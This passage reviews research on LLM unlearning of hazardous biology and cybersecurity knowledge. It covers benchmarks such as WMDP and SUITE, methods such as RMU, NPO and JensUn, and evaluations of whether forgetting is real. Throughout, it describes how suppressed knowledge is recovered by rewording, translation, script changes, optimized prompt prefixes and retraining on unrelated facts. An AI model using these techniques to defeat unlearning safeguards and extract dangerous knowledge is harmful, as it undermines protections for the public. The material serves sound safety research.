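Pal and colleagues gave the unlearned models the openings of two ordinary medical passages from the forget set to continue, one about bacteria found in urine samples and the other about harmless viruses that carry vaccines into the body. The models produced strings of symbols and line breaks, or repeated "were" and "and", whether the unlearning had used the full set, the 5 per cent sample or the keywords alone. A model that had never read those papers would instead have written something fluent, though perhaps wrong.

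These passages came from the forget set, so RMU had trained the model to garble that kind of text. A cleaner test uses questions unrelated to the forget set. *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) replaced one wrong answer in each of MMLU's general-knowledge questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the forget documents. The right answer was still there, and the new wrong one was usually absurd, so the questions should have become easier. They generally did for the original Zephyr-7B, but the RMU version's score fell 28 points, close to the level of guessing.

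In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with nine unlearning methods. Accuracy fell by 23.3 per cent on average for RMU and two related methods, and by 43.3 per cent for NPO and similar methods. They compare the forget-set term to a backdoor trigger, a hidden cue that makes a tampered model misbehave, and argue that unlearning hides knowledge behind such triggers. The test shows only that the term acts as a trigger, not whether knowledge is hidden behind it.

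The results of Thaker and colleagues and of Dang and colleagues probably also apply to unlearning with 30-document samples, though neither group used them. When Pal and colleagues blended the weights of a small-sample model and a full-set model in various proportions, the blends did about as badly on WMDP as either model alone. This suggests that the two training sets changed the model in much the same way.

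WMDP doesn't come with a model that never saw the hazardous text. MUSE, another benchmark on which Pal and colleagues found the coreset effect, has one model trained on the Harry Potter books and a second prepared without them. The table gives average overlap with the correct text, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Continuing passages from the books | Answering questions about them |
|---|---|---|
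| Trained on the books | 99.56 | 58.32 |
| Never trained on the books | 14.30 | 28.90 |
| Unlearned with 5 per cent, RMU | 4.01 | 19.37 |
| Unlearned with 5 per cent, NPO | 0.00 | 3.48 |

A model that never trained on the books still gets some words right, from general English and from whatever it has picked up elsewhere. Unlearning with five per cent of the text did affect the other 95 per cent, but it left the models less able to respond than one that had never read the books.

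### Getting the answers back

Pal and colleagues also attacked their RMU models with an automated search for a prompt prefix that would restore the lost answers. Biology accuracy rose from 27.97 to 48.71 per cent in the 30-document models and from 30.54 to 52.29 per cent in the full-set model. By the same calculation as before, the prefix restored the 30-document models to about 60 per cent of their original above-chance accuracy and the full-set model to about 69 per cent.

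Like quantization, a prompt prefix can't teach a model virology, so most of the missing knowledge must still have been in the weights. After RMU, the model stopped giving hundreds of WMDP answers that the sample never stated, and this seems close to decisive evidence that it retained most of them.

The evidence for NPO comes from further training. Pal and colleagues trained NPO-unlearned models on up to 600 examples of school mathematics or news stories. WMDP accuracy began to recover, even though school mathematics contains no virology. In some of these tests, most clearly for biology after mathematics training, the models that had unlearned from small samples recovered faster and further than the model that had unlearned from the full set.

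Pal and colleagues suggest that the new training overpowers the unlearning when the new examples outnumber the forget documents. That may be right, but the small-sample models had gone through just as many unlearning steps, so the weakness would have to come from the lack of variety in their forget documents. Models with equal WMDP scores differed in how durable their forgetting was. A developer who chose the forget set by test score alone would have seen no reason to collect more than 30 documents, and would have ended up with a model whose unlearning is easier to undo.

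### Facts known to be outside the forget set

With WMDP, no one can say for certain which facts the sample left out. In *UPCORE*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) used short facts they could list individually, such as the city where a university has its headquarters. They sorted the facts into topics of around 400 facts each and made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model forget six topics, one at a time. Before each run, they removed the 10 per cent of facts that the model represented least like the rest. They had found that a more varied forget set damages the model more, and hoped that removing these outliers would limit the damage.

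The model forgot the outliers anyway. Before unlearning, it got all of them right, scoring 1.00. Its scores afterwards were as follows.

| Method | Outliers left out of the forget set | Random facts left out instead |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent (raising the error on the forget set) | 0.053 | 0.022 |
| Training the model to refuse | 0.127 | 0.169 |
| NPO | 0.231 | 0.206 |

Patil and colleagues' result is much cleaner evidence than WMDP offers that unlearning affects facts outside the forget set, even unusual ones. It is also a much easier case, because their forget set included nine-tenths of the facts and they tested the remaining tenth, whereas Pal and colleagues' forget set included one document in twenty.

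The forgetting also spread to facts the model was supposed to keep. Patil and colleagues tested neighbouring facts, which resembled the topic but did not belong to it. With the outliers removed, gradient ascent still lowered the score on these from 0.820 to 0.190. This is a loss of about 77 per cent, compared with about 95 per cent on the facts the model should have forgotten without being trained to forget them. Using the whole forget set lowered the neighbours' score slightly further, to 0.144, so the pruning helped a little. Many of the facts also share a sentence pattern and a small stock of answers. A model that has learned not to name a country after "is located in the country of" will fail on unlisted facts of the same form, regardless of what information it retains about them.

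### Later results, for and against

The closest follow-up from 2026 is by Bushipaka, D'Angelo and colleagues, in *GRACE*. They rewrote 200 WMDP biology questions as plain questions with answers, mixed them with 20,000 ordinary medical ones and trained models on the mixture. They then tested how well a program could find the 200 again from 20 known examples. Three search methods found between 56 and 88 per cent of the other 180, so the worst missed about 80. After unlearning, the models scored between 0.95 and 1 for forgetting on the complete target sets, averaged over this task and a similar one with Harry Potter. The choice of search method changed this score by at most 0.012.

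That agrees with the coreset effect, as Bushipaka and colleagues say. But their forgetting score approaches 1 once the model gives the correct wording a very low probability, so high scores barely distinguish between degrees of forgetting. And whenever a search missed a target, it put something else in the forget set, here usually an ordinary medical question. The models were therefore also unlearning medicine in general, which may partly explain why they forgot the missed items too.

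*DUET* (2026) offers more limited support, reporting about the same unlearning from 100, 200 and 500 examples. *PrivUn* (2026) finds that models forget personal records inside and outside the forget set to a similar degree at every forget-set size.

Other experiments found that coverage does matter. When the target is everything a model knows about one person or thing, *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) reports weaker unlearning as the forget set covers less of that knowledge. *RapidUn* (2025), which removes a planted bad behaviour, found that every method improved as the number of forget examples rose from 10 to 80. However, it held the other training settings fixed, whereas Pal and colleagues gave the smaller samples extra passes. Without those passes, they too would have seen an effect of size. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) compared two forget sets of 236 examples each. The set that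 included supporting facts gave better forgetting with all five methods, but it also did some damage to other knowledge. On WMDP, the choice of documents for the forget set hardly mattered.

*Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) most directly challenges the idea that unlearning a sample is always enough. It made two forget sets for each scientific paper, unlearned one and tested the model on the other. The forgetting carried over to the second set for some papers but not for others. The pattern was much the same in all six combinations of algorithm and forget set, which suggests that the result depends more on the paper than on the method. A developer working from a partial corpus would have to find out which kind of material they have, and could not do so by testing only facts from the forget set.

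## The same facts asked in other ways

A model can also retain a fact that the forget set states, and reveal it when asked in different words. This is easier to test than whether a model has forgotten unlisted facts, because the experimenter knows which facts the forget set contains and only has to vary the questions. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this called SUITE, which some standard methods failed almost completely.

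### Three ways to ask for one fact

SUITE has four topics: the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness and Britney Spears's conservatorship. For each topic, Peleg and colleagues collected 25 facts and three questions about each. One Challenger fact is that the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff.

- A direct question names the topic: how many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger break apart?
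- A reverse question supplies the fact and asks for the topic: which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff?
- An indirect question leaves out the name, so the model has to work out what the question is about: how far into its flight did the disaster of January 1986 happen?

Each question has 15 variants: ten paraphrases and five fill-in-the-blank versions. One language model wrote the variants for training and a different one wrote those for testing, so that a method couldn't succeed by learning one model's style. The indirect questions appear only in the test. A fact counts as forgotten only if no variant elicits it from the model. This rule comes from *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025).

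The rule suits hazardous knowledge, since an attacker needs only one wording that works. But it also gives the model many chances to guess, so a score of 4 per cent (one fact in 25) may come from guessing alone. SUITE holds out only wordings, and all 25 facts are in the forget set, so a good score is no evidence that forgetting reaches facts outside it.

### Training on direct questions only

Peleg and colleagues first imitated an older benchmark. Their forget set contained only direct questions about the Challenger disaster, and their retain set contained questions about other space missions. They ran several unlearning methods on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

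JensUn, from *Unlearning That Lasts*, trains the model to reply "No idea" to forget questions and to keep its original predictions on retain questions. It measures how far the model is from each target with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a distance between probability distributions. This distance has an upper limit, so the forget term can't grow without limit as it does in gradient difference. JensUn++ is Peleg and colleagues' refinement of JensUn. The table gives the percentage of the 25 facts that the model still revealed.

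| Method | Direct questions | Direct or indirect | Reverse questions | Any question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| RMU | 4 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| NPO | 16 | 28 | 92 | 96 |
| Gradient difference | 0 | 12 | 8 | 16 |
| JensUn | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

A developer who tested RMU only with paraphrases of the direct questions would conclude that one of the 25 facts had survived. The indirect questions recover another 19, and the reverse questions recover all 25.

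The reverse scores probably overstate what the models know, though. Only two space shuttles were lost, so a model could answer "Challenger" to the example above without knowing about the 73 seconds. NPO also does badly on the reverse questions because it lowers the probability of the listed answers, such as "73 seconds", and "Challenger" is never among them. The indirect questions are better evidence because they have the same answers as the direct ones.

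Gradient difference looks much better than NPO here, but it lowered the model's accuracy on general knowledge from 86 to 64 per cent and its average over all of SUITE's retain questions from 51 to 24. Every method also destroyed most of what the model knew about the shuttle apart from the disaster, such as the year of its first flight. Accuracy on those questions fell from 44 per cent to 16 or lower.

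### What RMU reacted to

Peleg and colleagues also asked the unlearned models ten harmless questions containing the word "Challenger", such as which carmaker sells a muscle car of that name. The RMU model produced gibberish for all ten. When the researchers wrote "challenger" with a lowercase "c", the model gave plausible but often wrong answers.

Changing a capital letter changes the tokens the model receives, even though the question means the same thing. RMU had evidently trained the model to break down on one token. Every direct question contains that token, while the indirect and reverse questions don't, which explains the jump from 4 per cent to 80 and 100. The virus name that disrupted answers to unrelated exam questions in the WMDP tests was the same kind of trigger, but here there is direct evidence that the facts were available whenever the trigger was absent.

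### Adding reverse questions and a finer retain set

The full SUITE training data add the reverse questions to the forget set. They also make the retain set much more specific by including other facts about the shuttle, questions that use "Challenger" to mean something else, and questions with the same sentence pattern as a forget question but a different subject, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to finish a race.

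| Method | Facts revealed by any question, direct-only training | Same, full training | Retain accuracy, direct-only training | Same, full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 100 | 100 | 46.9 | 49.8 |
| NPO | 96 | 12 | 40.8 | 39.8 |
| Gradient difference | 16 | 4 | 23.8 | 45.2 |
| JensUn | 12 | 0 | 45.7 | 49.1 |
| JensUn++ | 4 | 0 | 47.1 | 50.5 |

Much of NPO's improvement is unsurprising, because the models had now trained on reverse questions. But the richer data also helped somewhat with indirect questions, which were in neither training set. On direct and indirect questions together, NPO's figure fell from 28 to 12 per cent and gradient difference's from 12 to 4. The forget and retain sets changed together, so it's hard to say how much each contributed, but pairing their questions clearly matters. In the full training, each forget question comes with a retain question in the same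 format. When Peleg and colleagues dropped this pairing, the share of facts that gradient difference left accessible rose from 4 to 40 per cent.

After unlearning with RMU, the model still revealed 68 per cent of the facts on direct and indirect questions and 96 per cent on reverse ones. Even with a learning rate ten times as high, it still revealed 76 per cent of the facts, and its MMLU score fell to 23.5 per cent, which is no better than guessing.

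Peleg and colleagues report this as a new limitation of RMU but don't settle its cause. A likely cause is that SUITE's forget and retain questions share names and sentence patterns, so the early layers that RMU edits probably represent them similarly. The two halves of RMU's objective then conflict, as they seem to have done in the WMDP experiments with retain text close to the forget text. If this is the cause, RMU can't make good use of a carefully drawn boundary between what to forget and what to retain, however much work a developer puts into the retain set.

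### Refusing from the middle of an answer

JensUn++ keeps the basic objective of JensUn and rescales its forget half during training:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_f\,\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_f + \lambda_r\,\mathcal{L}_r, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lVert g_r\rVert}{\lVert g_f\rVert+\epsilon}$$

The forget loss measures how far the model is from giving a refusal, and the retain loss how far it has drifted from its original predictions. The vectors g_f and g_r are the gradients of the two losses with respect to the model's output scores, so α stops either loss from drowning out the other. (The constant ε only prevents division by zero.)

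The forget examples also change. Half the time, the training text goes straight from the question to a refusal. The other half of the time, it includes the first few words of the true answer before the refusal, so the model learns to stop even after it has begun to answer. Without these partial answers, the model revealed 48 per cent of the Challenger facts instead of none when the questions changed. It did so even though its training loss had fallen below one in a million, which means it had learned the training examples almost perfectly.

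Peleg and colleagues then unlearned all four topics, 100 facts in total, one topic after another. On each of three models, JensUn++ left 3 per cent of the facts accessible. When they unlearned the four topics together in a Ministral model with 3 billion parameters, none of the 100 facts remained accessible. They then trained this model on the retain questions, which are about other facts, and 23 of the 100 became accessible again.

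### Where the probability goes

Gradient ascent and NPO have a further problem even when the question stays the same, which *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls the squeezing effect. When asked about the language used by one of the invented authors in *TOFU*, the original model answered with a full sentence saying that she writes in English "to reach a global audience". NPO reduced the probability of that sentence to 0.06, which would normally count as success, but the model still replied that she mainly writes in English.

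Unlearning shifts much of the listed answer's probability to its paraphrases. Suppose the model gives the listed answer a probability of 0.90, two paraphrases 0.06 and 0.02, and everything else 0.02. If unlearning reduces the listed answer to 0.05 and the other candidates keep their proportions, the paraphrases rise to 0.57 and 0.19, and everything else rises to 0.19. The model still outputs the fact 81 per cent of the time, down from 98 per cent.

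Gradient ascent is slightly worse than this. Let z be the scores that the model turns into probabilities π, let y be the listed answer and v any other candidate. If the scores can move freely, one step of size η changes them by

$$\Delta z_y = -\eta\,(1-\pi_y), \qquad \Delta z_v = +\eta\,\pi_v$$

Each alternative thus gets a push in proportion to how likely it already was, and the likeliest alternatives are usually paraphrases.

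Li, Wang and colleagues checked this on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. They collected alternative answers from the original model, sorted them by probability and tracked them through training. The most likely ones were closest in meaning to the listed answer, and both methods at first made them even more likely. Gradient ascent eventually ruined the model, and these paraphrases became unlikely along with everything else, but under NPO they stayed likely. NPO's answers also remained much closer in meaning to the originals than those of a model never trained on the authors.

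One remedy is to use the model's own predictions to extend the forget set. The first version of this method samples the model's high-confidence answers and adds them to the forget set. The second penalizes the most likely alternatives word by word. On *TOFU*, the first version scored 0.61 on a combined measure of forgetting and usefulness, compared with 0.58 for NPO and 0.64 for the retrained model. The gain is modest, but the method helps developers assemble a forget corpus without having to think of every way to phrase an answer.

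The squeezing effect explains only part of the SUITE results. It concerns new wordings of the answer, while the indirect and reverse questions are new wordings of the question. It also doesn't apply directly to RMU, which never targets the probability of an answer.

### Facts learned in many wordings

How hard a fact is to unlearn also depends on how the model learned it. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) taught models facts about invented people, using either one wording per fact or three. They then had the models unlearn some of the facts and tested the models with wordings used in neither the teaching nor the unlearning.

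Their score summarizes how much of the other knowledge survives as the targeted facts disappear. A score of 0.5 means the model loses both at the same rate, and higher scores are better. These are the results for gradient ascent with one forget text per fact.

| How the model learned the facts | Llama-2-7B, family facts | Gemma-2-2B, family facts | Llama-2-7B, *TOFU* authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wording for every fact | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
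| Three wordings for facts to forget, one for the rest | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| One wording for facts to forget, three for the rest | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Three wordings for every fact | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Facts that appeared in several wordings in the training data were harder to unlearn selectively, though the difference was tiny for the invented authors. But when every fact had three wordings, unlearning was easier than when every fact had one. Wu and colleagues suggest that varied text makes a model store knowledge in a more orderly way, which would make single facts easier to target.

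Real training data contain many wordings of most facts, so the last row may be the closest match to pretraining. The second row would apply to a dangerous fact that appears in unusually many versions, for example because textbooks, reviews and news stories all repeat it. These experiments added the facts by fine-tuning, so both comparisons with pretraining are guesses.

Including three wordings of each fact in the forget set helped on the family facts, especially with a method that trains a copy of the model on the forget set and subtracts the resulting change in the weights. With that method, the score rose from 0.62 to 0.69 for Llama and from 0.59 to 0.66 for Gemma. The extra wordings made almost no difference on the invented authors.

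The other result is that gradient ascent could hardly remove one fact without the others when the models had learned each person's facts from paragraphs that mixed them together. Scores on the family facts dropped to 0.50 and 0.47, compared with 0.61 and 0.57 when each fact had its own sentence. Scientific papers also mix harmful and harmless facts, so a developer who wants to remove single facts from a paper should expect the same difficulty.

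### Other languages

Translation is a more drastic rewording. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, taught models invented facts in one language, unlearned them in the same language and then tested 174 combinations of language and script. They measured what was left with

$$R = \frac{p_U - p_O}{p_{FT} - p_O}$$

where p is the probability of the correct answer in the unlearned model (U), a model that never learned the facts (O) and the model before unlearning (FT). A value of 1 means that unlearning had no effect, and 0 means that the model is back to where it would be without the facts. To compare methods fairly, they stopped each one once it had closed about 95 per cent of the gap in the original language.

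Translating only the question made little difference, and RMU still removed 91 per cent of the model's access to the answers. When both question and answer were in another language, it removed 64 per cent, and only about a quarter in the worst language. Gradient difference overshot, leaving the answers less likely on average than in a model that had never learned them. These percentages are unreliable for some languages because the models were never very good at giving the facts in translation.

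Changing only the script of a question can be enough to recover an unlearned fact. In one example, Skow and colleagues unlearned a fact using Hindi questions written in Latin letters. The probability of the correct answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001 when the question was in Latin letters, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when the same question was in the usual Hindi script.

Other studies disagree about how much forgetting crosses languages. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) finds that it mostly stays in the language used for unlearning. In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), gradient ascent in English or Japanese made the facts almost inaccessible in every language tested, while gradient ascent in Arabic left noticeably more of them accessible. The same study attributes some of this spread to general damage to the model. In one setting, after NPO in Arabic, the model scored 0.596 in Arabic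 on the facts it was supposed to retain, but only 0.030 on average in other languages.

Peleg and colleagues also tried French, Spanish and role-play prompts after unlearning the four topics in turn, and these exposed at most two more facts per hundred. But their score already used the worst result from many English wordings, so translated prompts had fewer facts left to expose.

### From the Challenger to virology

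Nobody seems to have run a test like SUITE on WMDP. According to *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025), researchers have mostly tested the removal of whole capabilities with multiple-choice questions and rarely with open-ended ones. A multiple-choice score depends only on which letter the model picks. Li, Wang and colleagues also ran their method on WMDP and brought biology accuracy to 26 per cent, but that number can't show whether the model would still state a fact in different words.

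In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) rephrased and translated WMDP's questions, and also tried putting unrelated solved questions in front of them. They report increases in accuracy of up to 1,750 per cent, but these figures need careful interpretation. The published RMU version of Zephyr-7B scored 14.6 per cent on biology, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, because it often gave no valid answer. Translating the questions into Hindi, the most effective change, doubled the score to 29.3 per cent, mainly by getting the model to answer more often. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer fell from 39 to 32 per cent.

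Their clearest recovery was in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had been unlearned with a method based on gradient ascent. Its biology score rose from 3 to 37 per cent when the questions were in Hindi, compared with 71 per cent before unlearning. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) again found little recovery after RMU, with 9 to 19 per cent of written answers correct across several rewordings.

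Almost all of the knowledge was still in the weights, although rewording the questions had failed to bring it out. When Doshi and Stickland trained the same models on ordinary web text, biology accuracy returned to 66 per cent for Zephyr with RMU and 72 per cent for Llama with RMU, about where both had started. Rewording can therefore prove that a model still has a fact, but not that it has lost it.

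The exact SUITE numbers probably don't carry over to hazardous knowledge. The Challenger forget set is tiny, and one word occurs in every direct question, so RMU can very easily learn a filter for that word. WMDP's forget documents contain thousands of technical terms, and RMU disrupted answers to questions whose terms mostly weren't in the sample. This may be why rewording recovered so little on WMDP. RMU can therefore reach facts that its forget set never mentions in one experiment, but miss facts stated outright in the forget set in another.

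Other differences make hazardous knowledge the harder case. SUITE's answers are one to four words long, so there are few ways to phrase them, whereas a technical explanation can be worded in many ways. Technical subjects also have synonyms, abbreviations and descriptions that avoid the usual name, so an expert can ask an indirect question without meaning to. The largest model in the SUITE experiments has 9 billion parameters. A more capable model would presumably be better at working out what an indirect question refers to, so it might well reveal more of the unlearned knowledge.

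## Testing removal with independent held-out facts

Deeb and Roger's *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) introduces a harder test, because rewording can't show that a fact is gone. They make a model unlearn a set of facts, retrain it on some of them, and check whether it can then answer questions about the others. If it can, and the retraining could not have taught it those answers, those facts must still have been in the weights.

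### When a fact is gone

The paper bases its definition of removal on a thought experiment. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. In an imagined world, it was founded in 1949, and every document gives that year instead. A model trained there would have slightly different weights from one trained in the real world. If unlearning then removed the founding year from both models, nobody could tell from the weights which world a model came from. The weights might still differ because training involves chance, but no difference would depend on the year.

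In symbols, let Y be the answer, θ the weights after training and U the unlearning procedure. The procedure has removed the fact if and only if

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y)=0$$

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. A model that only suppresses the year fails this condition, while one trained without any document that reveals it passes.

The definition works only for facts that nobody could guess from other knowledge. Anyone who knows roughly what the WHO is can rule out a founding date a million years ago, so a model's weights will always carry some information about the date. But general knowledge doesn't help to choose between 1948 and 1949.

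### Retraining on T and testing on V

Nobody can calculate the mutual information between billions of weights and an answer, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They randomly divide the target facts into two groups, T and V, and unlearn both. An attacker then retrains the unlearned model on T and tests it on V. High accuracy on V means that the weights still contained the answers, while low accuracy suggests, but doesn't prove, that they didn't.

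Both T and V were in the forget set, and V is held out only from the retraining. The test therefore measures whether the model lost the facts in the forget set or merely stopped giving them. It does not measure whether forgetting spread to facts outside that set.

The facts used for retraining (T) have to be independent of the held-out facts used for testing (V). If T included the date a treaty was signed and V included a question about when the signing ceremony took place, retraining would teach the model the answer. When the facts are independent, an attacker can retrain the model on hundreds of them without this risk. In older tests, researchers retrained a model on the forgotten material itself and counted the steps until it answered correctly again, but no particular number of steps separates recovering knowledge from learning it afresh.

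The result is a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining on } T}$$

The recovery rate doesn't fall to zero when a fact is gone, because the questions have four options and a model can guess. If the original model scores 65 per cent, a model with no trace of the facts would score about 25 per cent, which is a recovery rate of 38 per cent (25/65). A recovery rate of 88 per cent would mean a score of about 57 per cent, and the model would keep four-fifths of the original accuracy above chance.

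### Four sets of facts

| Set | Contents | Where the model learned the facts | Reason to think them independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Twentieth-century events and their dates | Pretraining | One event's date rarely reveals another's exact year |
| MMLU | General exam questions in ten categories | Pretraining | T and V come from different categories |
| WMDP-Deduped | 785 biology and cybersecurity questions | Pretraining | Deeb and Roger filtered out near-duplicates and questions that test a skill |
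| Random Birthdays | Invented people and random birth years | Extra training before the experiment | A random generator chose the years |

WMDP needed heavy filtering because many of its 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions draw on the same facts. In all four cases, the forget text stated the facts in ordinary sentences and the test used multiple-choice questions.

### Knowledge from pretraining came back

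Deeb and Roger tested RMU, gradient difference and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. They counted only unlearning that reduced the model's accuracy on retained knowledge by at most 5 per cent. On the three sets of facts from pretraining, recovery rates were at least 88 per cent for every method, so most of the apparent forgetting was suppression.

The retain set limits how far the weights can move, but weakening its influence did little to help remove the facts. With RMU on the Years facts, the researchers pushed accuracy on retained knowledge down to 25 per cent, and retraining still brought back many of the forgotten dates.

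They also tried the test on a model they knew was only suppressing its knowledge. They taught the model random birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half, so the birthdays had to still be in the first half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35 per cent, while accuracy on the birthdays of other invented people stayed at 82 per cent. Retraining raised accuracy on the unlearned birthdays to 83 per cent.

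### Random birthdays did not

In the main experiment on Random Birthdays, by contrast, recovery was below 35 per cent for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, though it was still high for RMU. The model had known nearly all the birthdays, so 35 per cent is not far above guessing; a model that had never seen any of them got up to 31.2 per cent right after retraining on T. By this test, two of the three methods had removed most of the information.

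An earlier version of the paper reported that these facts came back too. Its dataset listed a few names twice with different birthdays, which Deeb and Roger noticed after a peer reviewer asked about duplicates. Once they corrected the data, the birthdays no longer came back after gradient difference or training on wrong answers.

The birthdays are both random and recently taught, so it's hard to say which property makes them differ. Deeb and Roger suspect that extra training changes a model only superficially and is therefore easy to reverse. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), which compares real faces and landmarks with invented ones, adds that invented facts are less entangled with the rest of a model's knowledge. *Editing as Unlearning* (2025) finds that basic unlearning methods seem to work better on taught facts than on facts from pretraining. Neither explanation fits RMU,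 which left even the birthdays recoverable. Presumably RMU leaves facts in the model, however the model learned them.

One dataset is weak evidence for a general rule. But models also learned the facts about invented authors in *TOFU*, and many of the facts in experiments on rewording and translation, shortly before the unlearning. Models learn real hazardous knowledge in pretraining, so successful removal in those experiments may not carry over to it.

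### From recovery to a shared mechanism

The argument from recovery to suppression has four premises.

1. The model could answer questions about V before unlearning and mostly could not afterwards.
2. After retraining on T, it could answer them again.
3. T neither contains the answers nor helps anyone to work them out.
4. The model has no source for the answers other than its weights and T.

If these premises hold, the answers were still in the weights after unlearning. Concluding that a shared mechanism was suppressing both groups also requires the premise that retraining on T can restore V only by undoing something that affected both.

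The third premise is the easiest to get wrong. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, trained a model on multiple-choice questions about some of the invented authors in *TOFU*. Its accuracy on questions about other invented authors rose significantly, even though the model predates the benchmark and could not have known about them. The questions evidently share patterns that help with guessing. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, found that answer length may give a similar clue in WMDP. Among the cybersecurity questions on which retraining raised accuracy, the correct answer was the longest option 52 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for the rest.

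Some of the recovery on WMDP probably comes from better guessing. That can't be the whole explanation, because the options in Years are all four-digit numbers and recovery there was just as strong. To check this properly, researchers would have to retrain a model that never knew the facts, as Deeb and Roger did with the birthdays. For biology, they could use the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data.

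The second premise depends on what counts as an answer. When Feng and colleagues scored retrained models by the letter they chose, accuracy on WMDP biology returned to about its original level. Accuracy did not fully recover when they scored the answer whose full text the model assigned the highest probability, especially after NPO. Picking the right letter still takes knowledge, unless the model is using a pattern in the options. But an attacker with no list of options might get much less out of the model.

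Feng and colleagues raise a related doubt about automated searches for a prompt prefix, which restored most of the lost WMDP answers after unlearning with small samples. A prefix of 100 tokens can hold about 1,500 bits, roughly enough to encode the correct answer letters that such an attack recovers. They trained one model on the test answers, optimized a prefix on it and gave the prefix to an ordinary model, whose accuracy rose from 39.9 to 53.8 per cent. A prefix can therefore carry answers from one model to another, which makes the earlier prefix results less decisive, at least where the search also uses the original model as a guide. The doubt doesn't apply to recovery after retraining on independent facts.

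### What the mechanism might be

Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, propose that unlearning adds an inhibitor, a small circuit that blocks a class of answers, and that retraining on any of the blocked facts disables the circuit and restores the rest. They tested this on a tiny classifier trained to recognize two groups of points on a plane, A and B. Unlearning both groups reduced accuracy on each to about zero. Relearning B alone brought accuracy on A back to 93 per cent.

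Qian and colleagues then unlearned in two stages. They first unlearned A while training the model to keep B, then unlearned both together. After this, relearning B brought A back to only 30 per cent, because the first stage had forced the classifier to block A separately and relearning B left that block in place. Relearning A still brought B back to 96 per cent. Unlearning with RMU in a 7-billion-parameter language model produced the same one-way pattern. This is good evidence for the last premise, because they changed how much the two groups shared and the recovery changed with it.

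Sondej and Yang describe the shared element as damage. A model can become less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" by losing that fact or by losing the meaning of "capital". Training on any other text about capitals will repair the second kind of loss. In 50 unlearning runs, they found that retraining reversed only the forgetting that occurred after general performance had worsened by 0.1 per cent.

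Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, give a mathematical version. They break a model's activations into directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along each. Many texts share the high-variance directions, while the low-variance ones are more specific. In a simplified linear model, the share of the change along direction k that retraining reverses is about

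$$1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,n}$$

where σ_k² is the variance along that direction, n the number of retraining steps and c a constant. If retraining reverses 90 per cent of the change along one direction, it reverses only about 2 per cent along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Xiao and colleagues found that unlearning mostly changed the high-variance directions, and that retraining often reversed more than 90 per cent of those changes.

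These accounts are compatible, since an inhibitor could well act along high-variance directions. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) instead attributes the recovery to shared syntax. If so, T and V may share sentence patterns more than subject matter. The facts within each of Deeb and Roger's sets do share sentence patterns, except perhaps in MMLU.

### Does the same mechanism explain spread?

It probably explains much of it. If unlearning damages something that many facts depend on, unlisted facts that depend on it will suffer too. Sondej and Yang compared the weight changes that would unlearn different facts in a small Llama model. The change for "The capital of France is Paris" overlapped 84 per cent with the change for "The capital of Spain is Madrid", but by only about 10 per cent or less with facts about chemistry or composers. (These figures measure the similarity of the changes,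 which isn't the same as the share of answers lost.)

In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) examined what the directions represent in a model unlearning WMDP biology. The high-variance directions corresponded to broad terms such as "virus" and "outbreaks" and to very common words such as "the", while the low-variance ones corresponded to niche technical content. Standard unlearning methods and retraining attacks both concentrated their changes in the high-variance directions. This would explain why forgetting reaches virology that no document mentioned, why knowledge of harmless virology degrades, why a few documents work about as well as hundreds, and why retraining on other biology facts undoes the forgetting.

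If this is right, easy spread and easy recovery have the same cause. Qian and colleagues' staged method is consistent with this, because its first stage makes A harder to recover by training the model not to let forgetting spread from A to B. Methods that change only what is specific to each fact should last longer but reach fewer facts outside the forget corpus, so a developer would need a much more complete one. Sondej and Yang expect that full safety in biology and cybersecurity would require unlearning orders of magnitude more facts than WMDP contains.

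Some evidence weighs against such a strict trade-off. RepSelect restricts its changes to the more specific directions, yet ten forget examples produced more than half of its full effect on harmful answers about animal abuse. However, that result concerns a tendency to respond in a certain way, and Sondej and colleagues did not vary the number of examples for hazardous knowledge.

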